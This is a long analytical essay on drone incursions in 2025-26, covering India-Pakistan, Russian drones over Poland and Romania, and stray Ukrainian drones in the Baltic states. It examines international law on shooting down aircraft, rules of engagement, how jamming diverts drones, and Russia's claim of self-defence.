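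American officials did much of the persuading for a ceasefire. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next evening, after what officials described as alarming intelligence, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. The worst night of the conflict followed within hours. The next morning Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief and seems to have secured his agreement to a ceasefire. India replied that any ceasefire proposal had to come through the hotline.

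Pakistan thanked the United States, while India insisted that the two armies had settled the matter between themselves. Both accounts are partly true. This ambiguity probably helped, because each government could tell its public the version it preferred, but ambiguity about the facts had made the drone exchange worse two days earlier.

### Changes since the ceasefire

Two days after the ceasefire, Modi announced a "new normal" in which India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. Applied literally, this removes the limit that India observed on 7 May, when it did not attack Pakistan's armed forces. Clary suggests that India may have lost aircraft because this limit left Pakistan's air defences intact. Indian planners therefore have a military reason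 to strike those defences first next time, but the "unwilling or unable" doctrine would not cover an attack on soldiers who had not yet done anything.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* predicts that the next conflict will begin this way, with long-range missiles that home in on radars. If Pakistan expects this too, it has a reason to act before its radars are destroyed. Chauhan also disclosed that one principle of Indian planning in 2025 was to deliver the final strike. That can end a conflict only if the other side does not strike back, and a Pakistani interviewee told McClafferty that the next crisis "will not start from zero".

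Both countries are buying more drones and training for drone warfare. According to Hasnain's *Beyond Conventional War*, a Turkish company agreed in September 2026 to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones over three years, in a deal that allows for local production. In November, India's defence minister told air force commanders to be fully ready for one-way attack and counter-drone operations, the Hindi-language news site Patrika (2026) reported.

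Smaller incidents have continued along the Line of Control. Indian troops shot down a suspected Pakistani drone in the Akhnoor area on 31 July 2026 and found a memory card in it. *Drone shot down over Akhnoor, along LoC* (Kandhari, 2026), citing Indian officials, reports about a dozen drone incursions and infiltration attempts in the Jammu region since June. In late August, Indian soldiers fired at more drones further along the line, and the drones turned back. Like the crash of an Indian drone on the Chinese border in 2017, these incidents do not seem to have led to fighting between the states involved. Soldiers on the Line of Control have apparently learned to treat a single small drone as routine, although their governments have not agreed on rules for larger ones.

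## Russian drones over Poland and Romania, 2025 and 2026

Poland and Romania are at peace with Russia, but both border Ukraine, which Russia attacks with drones almost every night. Some of those drones cross into Poland and Romania. The two governments can't treat these crossings as routine, because some of the drones carry explosives. Both countries belong to NATO, whose members have promised in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

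### The night of 9–10 September 2025

During a large attack on Ukraine, Russian drones repeatedly entered Poland over about seven hours, from late on 9 September until the next morning. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament on 10 September that Poland had recorded 19 violations. Polish officials later spoke of 21 drones. Schmitt's analysis on Just Security gives more than 24, and dates the incursion to 11 September, a day late. Early counts were bound to change, because search parties were still finding wreckage and a low-flying drone can drop off the radar and reappear as a new track. The public evidence probably doesn't support a more precise figure than roughly twenty.

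Some of the drones were Geran-2 attack drones, and others were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia uses to confuse air defences. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down four. Most of the rest crashed in the countryside without hurting anyone. The worst damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a faulty missile from a Polish F-16 probably caused it.

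Russia's defence ministry said that it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to discuss the matter. Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming had pushed drones off course. Poland's government considered the incursion deliberate. The public evidence doesn't establish whether it was. Jamming can divert many drones at once if they fly the same route, but so many had never entered Poland in one night.

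Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can request if it thinks its security is threatened. Article 4 commits the other members only to talk. On 12 September NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that added aircraft and air defences along the alliance's eastern border. Russia did not retaliate for the loss of the four drones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's findings but only weakly supports them, because Russia had never expected to get the drones back.

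### Romania and the Galați strike

On 13 September 2025 a Geran-2 drone flew over Romania for nearly an hour. Two Romanian F-16s tracked it until it left but did not shoot it down.

The defenders had much less time in the next serious case. On 29 May 2026 a drone carrying explosives hit the roof of an apartment block in Galați, a port on the Danube. Coca-Constantinescu's *Romania dispatch*, a report for the legal news site JURIST, says the drone put a 14-year-old boy and a 53-year-old woman in hospital. Radar had tracked it into the south of the city, but the defence ministry said there was "no opportunity" to intercept it in the time available. Russia launched 232 drones at Ukraine that night.

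Romania held Russia fully responsible, expelled the Russian consul in Constanța and closed the consulate there. Vladimir Putin denied responsibility and suggested that the drone might be Ukrainian. Ukrainian drones had indeed strayed into the Baltic states, but both Romania and NATO's military headquarters identified this one as Russian. Russia promised to respond to the closure of the consulate. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, condemned the strike, but the allies did not hold Article 4 consultations, let alone invoke Article 5.

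An armed drone had injured civilians in a NATO country, and the immediate response was diplomatic. Coca-Constantinescu argues that Russia may be legally responsible even if nobody aimed at Galați, because mass attacks so close to the border predictably send some drones across it. Romania can use this argument to blame Russia without proving intent, and if it doesn't allege intent, it has less reason to call the strike an attack on itself.

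### Poland in November 2026

By 2026 Poland also had to deal with cruise missiles. On 30 July a Russian Kh-101 flew about 100 km into the country and exploded in a field. In September, Tusk told parliament that, according to Polish intelligence, Russia planned to strike Ukraine's supporters with drones and missiles and present the strikes as accidents (YAC News, *Russian missiles hit Poland again, Tusk rejects any accident*, 2026). Whether or not the intelligence was right, a Russian claim of malfunction would now look like part of the plan, even if it were true.

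Early on 20 November, during another very large attack on Ukraine, Polish forces tracked 11 objects that might enter the country. Three did, and crashed without hurting anyone. *Rockets and a drone. Several Russian objects entered Poland* (Jagnieża, 2026) reports that the defence minister identified two as missiles and the third as most likely a jet-powered drone. Prosecutors later said that all three were recently built Kh-101 missiles, according to NV's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, officials mistook a missile for a drone even after it had crashed in Poland, and a radar operator would have had much less information with which to identify it.

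A Swedish fighter pilot tried to intercept one of the missiles. Meier (2026), in *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland*, explains that a NATO air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, had authorised pilots to fire once they had identified a target and met the centre's other conditions. Neither the pilot nor the aircraft's cameras could identify the object in the very bad weather, so the pilot held fire. Tusk called the incursion "an intentional provocation".

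Three nights later, a Russian jet-powered drone crossed the border near the village of Dorohusk. The Polish military's operational commander authorised his forces to shoot it down. The drone then turned east, and the command decided not to fire because of the danger to civilians on the ground, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026).

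The military has not published the drone's route. One unofficial track shows it covering 70 km in 11 minutes, or about 380 km/h. A Ukrainian monitoring channel put its time over Poland at about eight minutes, and other posts placed it near the city of Chełm, 25 km inside the country. At 380 km/h, it would have taken about four minutes to get there from the border, while a propeller-driven drone flying at 180 km/h would have taken more than eight.

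Paweł Zalewski, the deputy defence minister, said Poland assumed the flight was deliberate. NATO ambassadors had met that afternoon to discuss the missiles, and he didn't think the timing was a coincidence. According to YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026), he also said Poland couldn't tell whether the drone was armed or a decoy, although sources close to his ministry described it as a reconnaissance drone with cameras. Even though Poland assumed the flight was deliberate, he opposed expelling Russia's ambassador because that might risk war.

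### Three legal grounds for shooting

Schmitt identifies three grounds on which a state may destroy an intruding military aircraft. The requirements differ for drones and crewed aircraft.

| Ground | Against a drone | Against a crewed aircraft | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing the airspace | Allowed, if domestic law permits it | Only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat | The state's own airspace |
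| Self-defence | Allowed if an armed attack is under way or imminent and force is necessary | The same, but usually after an order to leave | May extend to the launch site |
| Enforcing neutrality | Allowed if the violation is serious and the drone doesn't leave | The same, after a demand to leave or land | The state's own airspace |

The first ground makes the largest difference, because only a crew has a right to life. If a jet threatens somebody's life, the state can usually claim self-defence anyway. One objection to using police powers against drones is that military aircraft, including drones, are normally immune from another state's law enforcement. Schmitt answers that aircraft can lose this immunity if they abuse their status.

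Allied aircraft can help police a country's airspace, but only as far as that country permits. If Romania allowed allies to shoot down drones only near sensitive sites, an allied pilot who destroyed one elsewhere would violate Romania's sovereignty.

Force used in self-defence must be necessary, which is also easier to show against a drone than against a crewed aircraft. A state can tell a pilot to leave, but it may have no way to contact a drone's operator, and a one-way attack drone may have no operator controlling it in flight.

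Neutrality law protects states outside a war from its belligerents, and obliges them to keep belligerents off their territory. The main treaties date from 1907, and lawyers have since applied the same principles to the air. A neutral state must use its available means to stop a belligerent's military aircraft from crossing its airspace. It should make the aircraft land if possible, and may shoot it down if it refuses. Switzerland shot down aircraft from both sides in the Second World War. Neutrality law doesn't require an armed attack before a state uses force, so it could justify shooting down a jet that ignores orders to leave but threatens nobody.

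Poland and Romania have supported Ukraine heavily, so Russia could deny that they are neutral. Schmitt says that the prevailing international view still treats NATO members as neutral. If Poland and Romania are neutral, they have the same duty to stop Ukrainian drones as Russian ones.

Haque and Ingber's warning that self-defence is the more dangerous justification applies here too, because it is the only one of the three grounds that can justify force outside the state's own airspace. Martisiute (2025), in *Russia’s aerial incursions in the Baltic*, proposes that NATO prepare to strike launch sites in Belarus or Russia-linked ships if it has evidence of an imminent mass drone attack. Martisiute accepts that even if such a strike were lawful, it could look like aggression and might not deter Russia. For a single drone over Polish fields, policing is the safest justification, because it doesn't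 commit anyone to claiming that Russia has attacked NATO.

### When is an intrusion an armed attack?

Schmitt and the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, differ on crewed aircraft. Both accept the International Court of Justice's view that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and both think Poland could claim self-defence when it shot down drones in September 2025.

Three armed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace on 19 September 2025. Schmitt thinks Estonia could reasonably have treated them as an armed attack that might be unfolding, because they were armed, ignored demands to leave, and came at a time of high tension. But EPC's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* (2025) says the flight was a use of force but not in itself an armed attack. It says self-defence would have required signs of an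 overwhelming threat that left no time to deliberate, such as a squadron taking off towards a critical target.

The EPC argues that Poland could not know whether the drones were armed until they hit something, so it could treat any of them as an act of aggression. On its own, this argument would also apply to a crewed jet such as a MiG-31, which is more likely to be armed than a Gerbera drone and whose pilot's intentions are also unknown to anyone on the ground. A better explanation for the EPC's distinction between drones and crewed jets is that a one-way attack drone is itself the munition, so its flight towards a target is already the attack, while a pilot can still decide not to fire. But that explanation doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone like the one reported over Poland in November 2026.

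Schmitt argues instead that a state that has been threatening its neighbours should bear the risk that they misread its aircraft. This seems fair when one side is plainly the aggressor. But in many crises each government thinks the other is making the threats, and the principle would then allow both to shoot on suspicion. The EPC's stricter test for crewed aircraft is safer in those cases, though it could leave a state waiting too long if a jet has come to attack.

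The legal position can change during a single flight, as it did with the drone of 23 November. While the drone was flying towards Chełm, Poland could argue that it needed to stop a possible attack. That argument became much weaker once the drone turned back towards Ukraine, although the policing ground still allowed Poland to fire. The Polish command explained its decision by citing the risk to civilians and did not mention the law.

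### From law to orders

NATO's rules of engagement are confidential. According to Martisiute, they start with radio warnings, then move to visual signals and escort, with force as a last resort except in self-defence. The early steps do little against a drone, so defenders must decide sooner whether to use force. The allies agree the rules by consensus, and NATO's supreme commander in Europe has authority over their use. But national forces can act independently under their own rules, and the country whose aircraft fires is responsible for using lethal force. A pilot on a NATO mission may therefore have the alliance's permission to fire but not their own government's. In 2025, for example, Spain declined to authorise its fighters in Lithuania to attack Russian aircraft.

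The two November cases show two ways to assign the decision. On 20 November, the NATO centre set the conditions in advance and left the final choice to the pilot. On 23 November, the Polish operational commander gave permission for a particular drone, but the command then decided not to use it. No government has said how many minutes it takes to get such permission. In the second case, it came quickly enough for the command to reconsider before the drone left, and the whole incursion probably lasted 8 to 11 minutes.

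On 1 October 2026, Poland changed its rules for firing on foreign aircraft, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal (2026) reported. In peacetime, pilots previously had to see an aircraft before they could fire at it. They can now rely on what the defence ministry calls "positive identification", which combines speed, height, flight path and the lack of a friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Notes From Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026) quotes the deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk, who said that jet-powered drones and cruise missiles leave very little time to react.

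Either the pilot or the operational commander can now decide on such data, which may include information from Ukraine. According to InternetUA (2026), another Ukrainian site, Tomczyk said this was new within NATO and that Poland had normally reserved the power for war or a state of emergency. A missing transponder signal, an odd route or entry into a closed zone is not enough on its own, and several signs must support the same conclusion.

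USS *Vincennes* had much of this data in 1988 and still shot down an airliner. Closing the airspace near the border to other traffic should make such a mistake less likely. If the new test wrongly marks one innocent aircraft in a thousand as hostile, and 2,000 innocent aircraft pass through for every real intruder, it will produce two false targets for each real one. A closure that cut the 2,000 to 20 would reduce this to one false target for every fifty intruders.

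Positive identification can show that an object is probably a Russian drone, but not whether it carries explosives or where it will turn next. Zalewski was uncertain about this on 23 November.

According to Coca-Constantinescu, Romania's Law 73 of 2025 also gave its armed forces a domestic legal basis for shooting down unauthorised aircraft under specific conditions. The law was in place when the drone hit Galați, but it couldn't give the defenders more time to respond.

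### Should junior officers decide?

Supporters of faster decisions argue that hesitation encourages further incursions. Schmitt says Russia is apparently using the flights to test NATO's reaction times and look for gaps in its defences, and Martisiute argues that Russia has no incentive to stop if it faces no consequences. In 2025 Poland, Czechia and Sweden wanted to shoot down intruders, and Martisiute urged NATO to adopt a clear alliance-wide rule for doing so. On this view, letting a pilot or local commander decide would shorten the time between detecting a drone and firing on it, and Russia would know the rule in advance.

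Germany urged restraint, and some allies feared that Russia was trying to provoke an overreaction. A pilot who decides in seconds may hit the wrong aircraft or drop wreckage on a town, and the damage in Wyryki suggests that defensive missiles can also endanger civilians. The Kremlin has also threatened war if NATO shoots down one of its aircraft. Martisiute replies that Russia did not carry out its earlier threats over arms deliveries to Ukraine. But those deliveries did not involve NATO pilots killing a Russian crew, so Russia's response to them is weak evidence of how it would react to the loss of a jet, and better evidence that it would tolerate the loss of a drone.

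So far, the public record gives little reason to think that delays in getting permission to fire let intruders through. 24 Kanal reports that Polish forces had been on alert since 1:40 a.m. on 20 November and had Ukrainian data on the incoming missiles. The Swedish pilot already had conditional permission to fire but lacked a clear identification. In the first Romanian case, the drone stayed for nearly an hour, which should have been long enough to consult a superior. Minutes mattered most at Galați, but Romania's ministry blamed the lack of time to intercept and did not mention a delayed order. Better sensors and more interceptors near the border would therefore probably help more than letting lower-ranking officers decide when to fire.

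It is also hard to tell whether Russia probes air defenses because countries hesitate to shoot down its drones. Poland shot down four drones in September 2025, and the incursions continued. But Russia also kept attacking western Ukraine, so drones would have strayed across the border whatever Poland did.

### Shooting down drones over Ukraine

Defenders can gain time by firing before a drone reaches the border. Intercepting the 23 November jet drone 50 km inside Ukraine would have given them nearly eight more minutes. Martisiute supports such interceptions and reports that Poland amended its law to permit strikes on Russian objects over Ukraine.

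On 1 December 2026 Rutte said that the NATO allies had long discussed shooting down drones over Ukraine without reaching agreement, according to B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026), a Danish news report. He insisted that NATO had all the tools it needed to defend its own territory, and said that the whole eastern flank had moved that year from air policing to air defence. According to the article, early interception could prevent violations of NATO airspace, but Russia might see it as NATO actively entering the war.

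The legal difficulty is that neither policing nor neutrality allows Poland to fire over another country. Ukraine could invite Polish missiles into its airspace, but its consent would not by itself justify using force against Russian weapons. Poland would have two main options:

- **Defending itself.** Poland could claim that a drone was about to attack Polish territory. It would have to judge this while the drone was still over Ukraine and might yet turn or hit a Ukrainian target.
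- **Defending Ukraine.** Russia's invasion is an armed attack, so Ukraine may ask other states to help repel it. This is the stronger argument for the right to use force, but it would make it much harder for Poland to claim that it was neutral. Russia could argue that Poland had joined the war and that the batteries involved were military targets.

The events of 20 November show why the first option would be difficult to stick to. Of the 11 objects that Polish forces considered threatening, only three crossed the border. Under a rule to fire at every approaching threat, Poland could have shot at eight objects that never reached its territory. Russia could then fairly say that Polish missiles were defending Ukraine, although Poland would call the shots a precaution.

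Supporters can reply that interceptions kill no Russians and destroy only weapons that Russia has already launched. That makes immediate anger less likely, but if NATO's interceptors made Russia's attacks on western Ukraine fail, Russia would have a military reason to attack the launchers, which could kill their crews. Limiting interceptions to a narrow strip along the border would reduce this incentive but give up much of the extra time.

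## Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Russia's claim of self-defence, 2026

Farther north, most of the drones that strayed into NATO countries in 2026 were Ukrainian. They were heading for Russian oil ports but ended up over Finland or the Baltic states of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Russian electronic defences probably pushed them off course, as Ukraine and the Baltic governments say. Russia says the four countries let the drones through, and in April a senior Russian official argued that this could give Russia the right to use force against them in self-defence.

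### From a chimney in Estonia to the fall of a government

In late March Ukraine attacked the ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, near St Petersburg, five times in ten days. The two ports handle around 40 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports, according to *Russia very unlikely to escalate after Ukraine uses NATO airspace* (Petric, 2026), an assessment for the defence intelligence company Janes. On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed in Lithuania, whose radars had not detected it. Two days later one crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply (OSW, *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*). On 29 March two more drones came down near Kouvola in Finland.

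The Baltic governments mostly blamed Russia. Estonia's defence ministry said the drones had entered without authorisation but linked this to Ukraine's defence against Russian aggression. Finland's defence minister told his Ukrainian counterpart that drones should not enter Finland or any other NATO country.

On 7 May three drones crossed into Latvia from Russia. One exploded at an oil storage site about 40 km from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. The damage was slight, but Prime Minister Evika Siliņa dismissed her defence minister over the lack of air defences, lost a coalition partner and had to resign (Hallam, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, 2026; Reuters, *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026).

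On 19 May Estonian forces tracked a drone that crossed from Russia at around noon. A Romanian F-16 on a training flight destroyed it with a single missile at 12:14. NATO told Reuters that its Baltic air-policing mission had never before fired a missile in the alliance's defence. Ukraine apologised to Estonia for the drone and did not complain about losing it. But Ukraine depends on these countries' support, so we can infer little from its calm response about how a rival would react.

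The next morning a suspected drone flew from Belarus towards Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Newsday reported that the airport closed and guards took the president and prime minister to shelters. Although Belarus is Russia's closest ally, its military had warned Lithuania and Latvia that drones might be coming, according to a Lithuanian general quoted by the public broadcaster LRT (2026). On 8 June French jets shot down another drone over Latvia.

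### How jamming and spoofing divert a drone

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out.

A jammed drone may crash, or it may switch to inertial navigation, which estimates its position from its last known location and its own measurements of how it has moved since. Small errors build up. A drone meant to fly parallel to a border 10 km away will cross it after about 290 km if its heading is off by 2 degrees towards the border. At 180 km/h, that takes just over an hour and a half. With an error of 5 degrees, it will cross after about 115 km.

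A spoofer broadcasts false satellite signals that a drone's receiver accepts as genuine. If a drone is flying north towards Ust-Luga, with Estonia to its west, and the false signals place it 30 km east of its true position, the autopilot turns west to get back on course. The drone then flies 30 km west of its planned route, and may well be over Estonia, while its navigation software shows it on course.

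This is why a drone's track is weak evidence of what the Russian operators wanted. They could have chosen the false position simply to make drones miss the port, or to push them into Estonia. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it has intelligence that Russia deliberately does the latter. Michael Schmitt and Klonowska, in Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States*, think the available facts don't allow a confident answer. They note that spoofing can sometimes send a drone to specific coordinates, while the effects of jamming are much harder to control.

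Pushing drones across a border is also much easier than steering one into a particular target. A spoofer that covers a wide area gives every receiver the same false position, so it can't easily guide several drones to different places. To hit one oil tank, the spoofer's operators would need to know where the drone was and keep adjusting the signal. Deliberate diversion into Latvia is therefore more plausible than deliberate targeting of the oil site.

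A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine was deliberately flying its drones close to the Baltic borders because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this and said it chose routes that minimised the danger to its allies. If the Swedish source is right, these routes give Ukraine's drones some protection from Russian air defences but leave a much smaller margin for error.

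### Did software choose the Latvian oil site?

According to Schmitt and Klonowska, some commentators have suggested that the drone that hit a Latvian oil terminal on 7 May carried AI that could find targets without satellite navigation or a link to its operator. After Russian jamming, the software might have mistaken the terminal for a similar-looking Russian one. This explanation is conjecture. Schmitt and Klonowska call it conceivable but offer no evidence from the wreckage that the drone had such software.

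A drone could plausibly mistake a Latvian oil tank for a Russian one, because it can identify targets by comparing its camera view with stored images, and oil tanks look much the same in any country. Ukraine's engineers could forbid attacks outside Russia, but a drone can't obey that rule if jamming prevents it from knowing where it is. They could also program it to abandon the attack whenever its position was uncertain. This would have protected Latvia, but it would let Russia stop every drone by jamming it, which is the problem such software is supposed to solve.

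A drone may also have hit the oil site by chance. Most of the stray drones fell in fields or flew out again, and nobody looks for a special explanation of those. With enough strays, one will eventually hit something valuable. But an oil site is a small target to hit by accident, so suspicion is reasonable.

If the conjecture is right, the damage in Latvia happened because a Ukrainian drone selected the tanks itself after Russian defences interfered with it, and no person in any of the three countries chose them. This danger differs from the machine-speed exchanges in RAND's game, because a long-range drone flies for hours and an operator watching its camera would have had time to notice the mistake. Slowing the drone down would not have helped, because it had no working link to an operator who could intervene.

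### Who is responsible for a diverted drone?

Schmitt and Klonowska argue that Russia is responsible for the diversions even though the drones were Ukrainian. Russia's armed forces, whose conduct legally counts as the state's own, almost certainly carried out the jamming or spoofing, and the drones would not have crossed the border without it. Russia can't plead that events were beyond its control, because its conduct contributed to them. It can't plead necessity either, because it created the danger to its ports by attacking Ukraine.

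Whether Russia broke a particular rule is a separate matter, and for some rules the answer depends on what it intended.

| Rule | If Russia meant to send the drones across | If the crossings were a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | Broken | Broken |
| Neutrality law | Broken | Probably broken, because Russia could foresee the risk |
| Ban on the use of force | Broken where drones caused damage, and arguably by the other armed drones too | Probably not broken, unless Russia knowingly disregarded the risk |
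| Armed attack, on the majority view | No, the damage was too slight | No |
| Armed attack, on the American view | Yes, at least for the oil site and the power station | Only if it was a use of force at all |

The rule on sovereignty applies regardless of intent, so it makes no difference whether Russia intended the drones to cross or whether onboard software made their route harder to predict.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is harder to apply, because it forbids force "against" another state. Schmitt and Klonowska take "against" to require some purpose. They note that governments have generally not treated stray munitions and navigational errors as uses of force against the country affected. Other lawyers think no purpose is required, since the article doesn't mention intent.

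Their reading may not hold if Russia knew, or should have known, that its defences were likely to send armed drones into neighbouring countries, and neither took precautions nor warned anyone. Such disregard could count as force "against" those countries. By May, Russian operators could have learned from the March crashes, so the incident at the oil site is harder to excuse than the one at the chimney.

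But Ukraine had the same warning. Schmitt and Klonowska call the drones' nationality legally irrelevant. This is right about Russia's responsibility, but it doesn't clear Ukraine. The drones also would not have crossed if Ukraine had not launched them, and two states can be responsible for the same damage. Ukraine's right to defend itself against Russia does not entitle it to fly drones over Estonia. It could plead that the jamming was beyond its control, but this plea is weaker if it knew the risk and still chose a route along the border. The Baltic governments have shown little interest in arguing that Ukraine is responsible. According to Reuters, Estonian officials told Kyiv that the incursions were unhelpful and that they expected better control.

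The table also shows how the American threshold for an armed attack could lead to more claims of self-defence. Under that threshold, Latvia might say that Russia attacked it on 7 May, while Russia says that Latvia is taking part in attacks on Ust-Luga, and both could base their claims on the same drone. Latvia's claim fails under the International Court of Justice's stricter test, but Latvia could still shoot down drones over its own territory and take countermeasures against Russia that don't involve force.

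Schmitt and Klonowska argue that if Russia deliberately diverted drones to cause harm, it started an international armed conflict with the countries concerned, however small the damage. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, came close to alleging this on 22 May when he said that Russia was "directing these drones into NATO territory", as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). Estonia has not treated the diversions as the start of a war. A government can evidently accuse Russia of acting on purpose without concluding that an armed conflict has begun, which leaves it room to keep the incident small.

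### Russia's claim

The Kremlin responded cautiously at first. On 31 March its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was assessing whether the attacks had come through NATO airspace and would take "appropriate measures" if anyone had granted permission.

Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council and defence minister when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, went further on 16 April. Zadorozhnyy, in *Russia threatens action against Finland, Baltics if Ukrainian drones strike*, quotes his remarks from the Russian state agency TASS. Shoigu said that either Western air defences were extremely ineffective or the four countries were deliberately letting Ukraine use their airspace, which would make them "actively complicit in the aggression against Russia". In the second case, he said, the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter would apply.

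The general principle has support in international law, including the law of neutrality. The UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression covers a state that places its territory at another state's disposal and lets it attack a third state from there. Belarus is a clear recent example, because it let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory in 2022, and the General Assembly deplored its involvement. If NATO states really had opened a corridor for Ukrainian drones, they couldn't avoid responsibility just by saying that the drones belonged to Ukraine.

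Russia's accusations then became more specific. On 18 May its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, claimed that Ukrainian drone crews had moved into Latvian military bases to attack Russia from there. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank cited by Euromaidan Press, read the statement as a strong hint that Russia would strike the launch sites and "Latvian decision-making centers". The same week, Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Russia would fire back, and Latvia's envoy called Russia's claim "pure fiction". In July Deputy Foreign Minister Mikhail Galuzin said again that the Baltic states were providing their airspace to Ukrainian drones (Sputnik's *Baltic States Provide Airspace for Ukrainian Drones Attacking Russian Infrastructure* (2026)).

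All the governments accused have rejected this. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland had never allowed such flights and that Ukraine had never asked them to. Anitta Hipper, a European Commission spokeswoman, said that the states concerned were clearly rejecting a "groundless assertion" and that the EU had seen no evidence for it (European Pravda's *EU says Russian accusations of "aggression" by Baltic states and Finland* (2026)). After Galuzin's statement, Latvia handed the Russian chargé d'affaires a note of protest, and the three Baltic chargés delivered their own in Moscow (the Russian tabloid Life.ru, 2026). Two days later, when a journalist asked whether Russia was ready to present its evidence, Peskov answered that Russia knew well where the drones were flying from and how (Sputnik's Georgian service, 2026).

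### Two failed attempts over Lithuania

The incursions continued into the autumn. On 1 September, when NATO aircraft were again in action over Estonia, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova threatened a devastating response to what Russia calls anti-Russian steps in the region (Noviny.sk's *Rusko hrozí Pobaltiu „ničivou“ reakciou. V Estónsku zasahovali lietadlá NATO* (2026)).

The longest pursuit came on the night of 10–11 November, during another Ukrainian attack on Ust-Luga. At about 1:20 a.m. Lithuanian forces detected a drone that had come from Belarus. It crossed briefly into Poland and returned to Lithuania. NATO pilots identified it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but held fire because it was over a built-up area. They later tried twice to shoot it down but failed. In the Biržai district, near the Latvian border, searchers found pieces of a missile that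 had missed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026).

The drone then flew north across Latvia while jets were still responding. According to the armed forces' account in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*, conditions were not suitable for shooting it down, partly because of the risk to civilians, and Latvia's interceptor drones were all stationed near the eastern border. Sensors lost the drone as it headed for Estonia. Two other drones had crossed the eastern border for a minute or two each. Finland temporarily restricted air and sea traffic in the eastern Gulf of Finland.

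The drone spent more than an hour over two NATO countries that night, so there was time to decide what to do. The pilots had authority to fire, since they did so, but they lacked a safe place to hit the drone and a missile that worked. They also had to distinguish drones from balloons, because observers reported dozens of suspected weather balloons drifting from Belarus along with the drones (Euronews' *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (2026)). Belarus had again warned Lithuania's defence minister that drones might be coming, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026).

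On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia while Russia's Leningrad region was under attack. Jets took off and Latvia launched an interceptor drone, which returned to its launch site. The Latvian military did not say where the intruding drone had come from or whether it had been destroyed (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Zakharova said the same day that Latvia had let Ukraine use its airspace and had given it tens of thousands of drones. But the response she mentioned was diplomatic, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

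### What would Russia have to show?

Stray drones alone don't prove consent. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Control over the territory was not enough to prove knowledge, but the Court accepted indirect evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, because Albania was watching the strait closely.

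Russia could meet such a test with evidence of agreed routes, launches from Latvian bases, or orders to let Ukrainian drones pass. It could also point to a long series of flights that the Baltic states tracked and did not try to stop. Evidence that the drones merely passed through would not be enough. The Janes assessment describes Ukraine as using NATO airspace, but a country can use another's airspace without permission.

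The November flight is probably Russia's best evidence that the Baltic states let Ukrainian drones use their airspace. The drone flew from Lithuania through Latvia towards Estonia on a night when Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga, which is consistent with an agreed corridor. But NATO pilots tried to destroy it, and earlier in the year they had shot down others over Estonia and Latvia. Governments that had agreed to let drones through would be unlikely to fire missiles at them, send their own leaders to shelters, or lose office over the damage. In several other cases the drones entered from Russia, which also counts against a secret route through the Baltic states to Russia.

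Shoigu's two possibilities also omit the most likely one, that air defences often detect the drones but can't always stop them safely. Where defences did fail, as the Lithuanian radars did in March, his first possibility applies, but even he didn't say that such a failure triggered Article 51. A neutral state is only obliged to use the means it has. Russia could try to fill the gap in its argument with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and would then have to prove only that the Baltic states failed to stop the drones, not that they consented to them. But the doctrine is contested even when applied to armed groups, and Ukraine is a state that Russia can fight directly.

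Even if Russia could prove consent, its claim would still face the objection that Russia started the war. The Charter gives no right of self-defence against a lawful act of self-defence. Schmitt and Klonowska make this point about Russia's electronic defences, but it applies equally here. Ukraine's strikes on ports that help to pay for the invasion are, in principle, a response to Russia's armed attack. A state that lent Ukraine its airspace at Ukraine's request could say that it was helping to repel that attack, which Article 51 also allows, and not joining an aggression.

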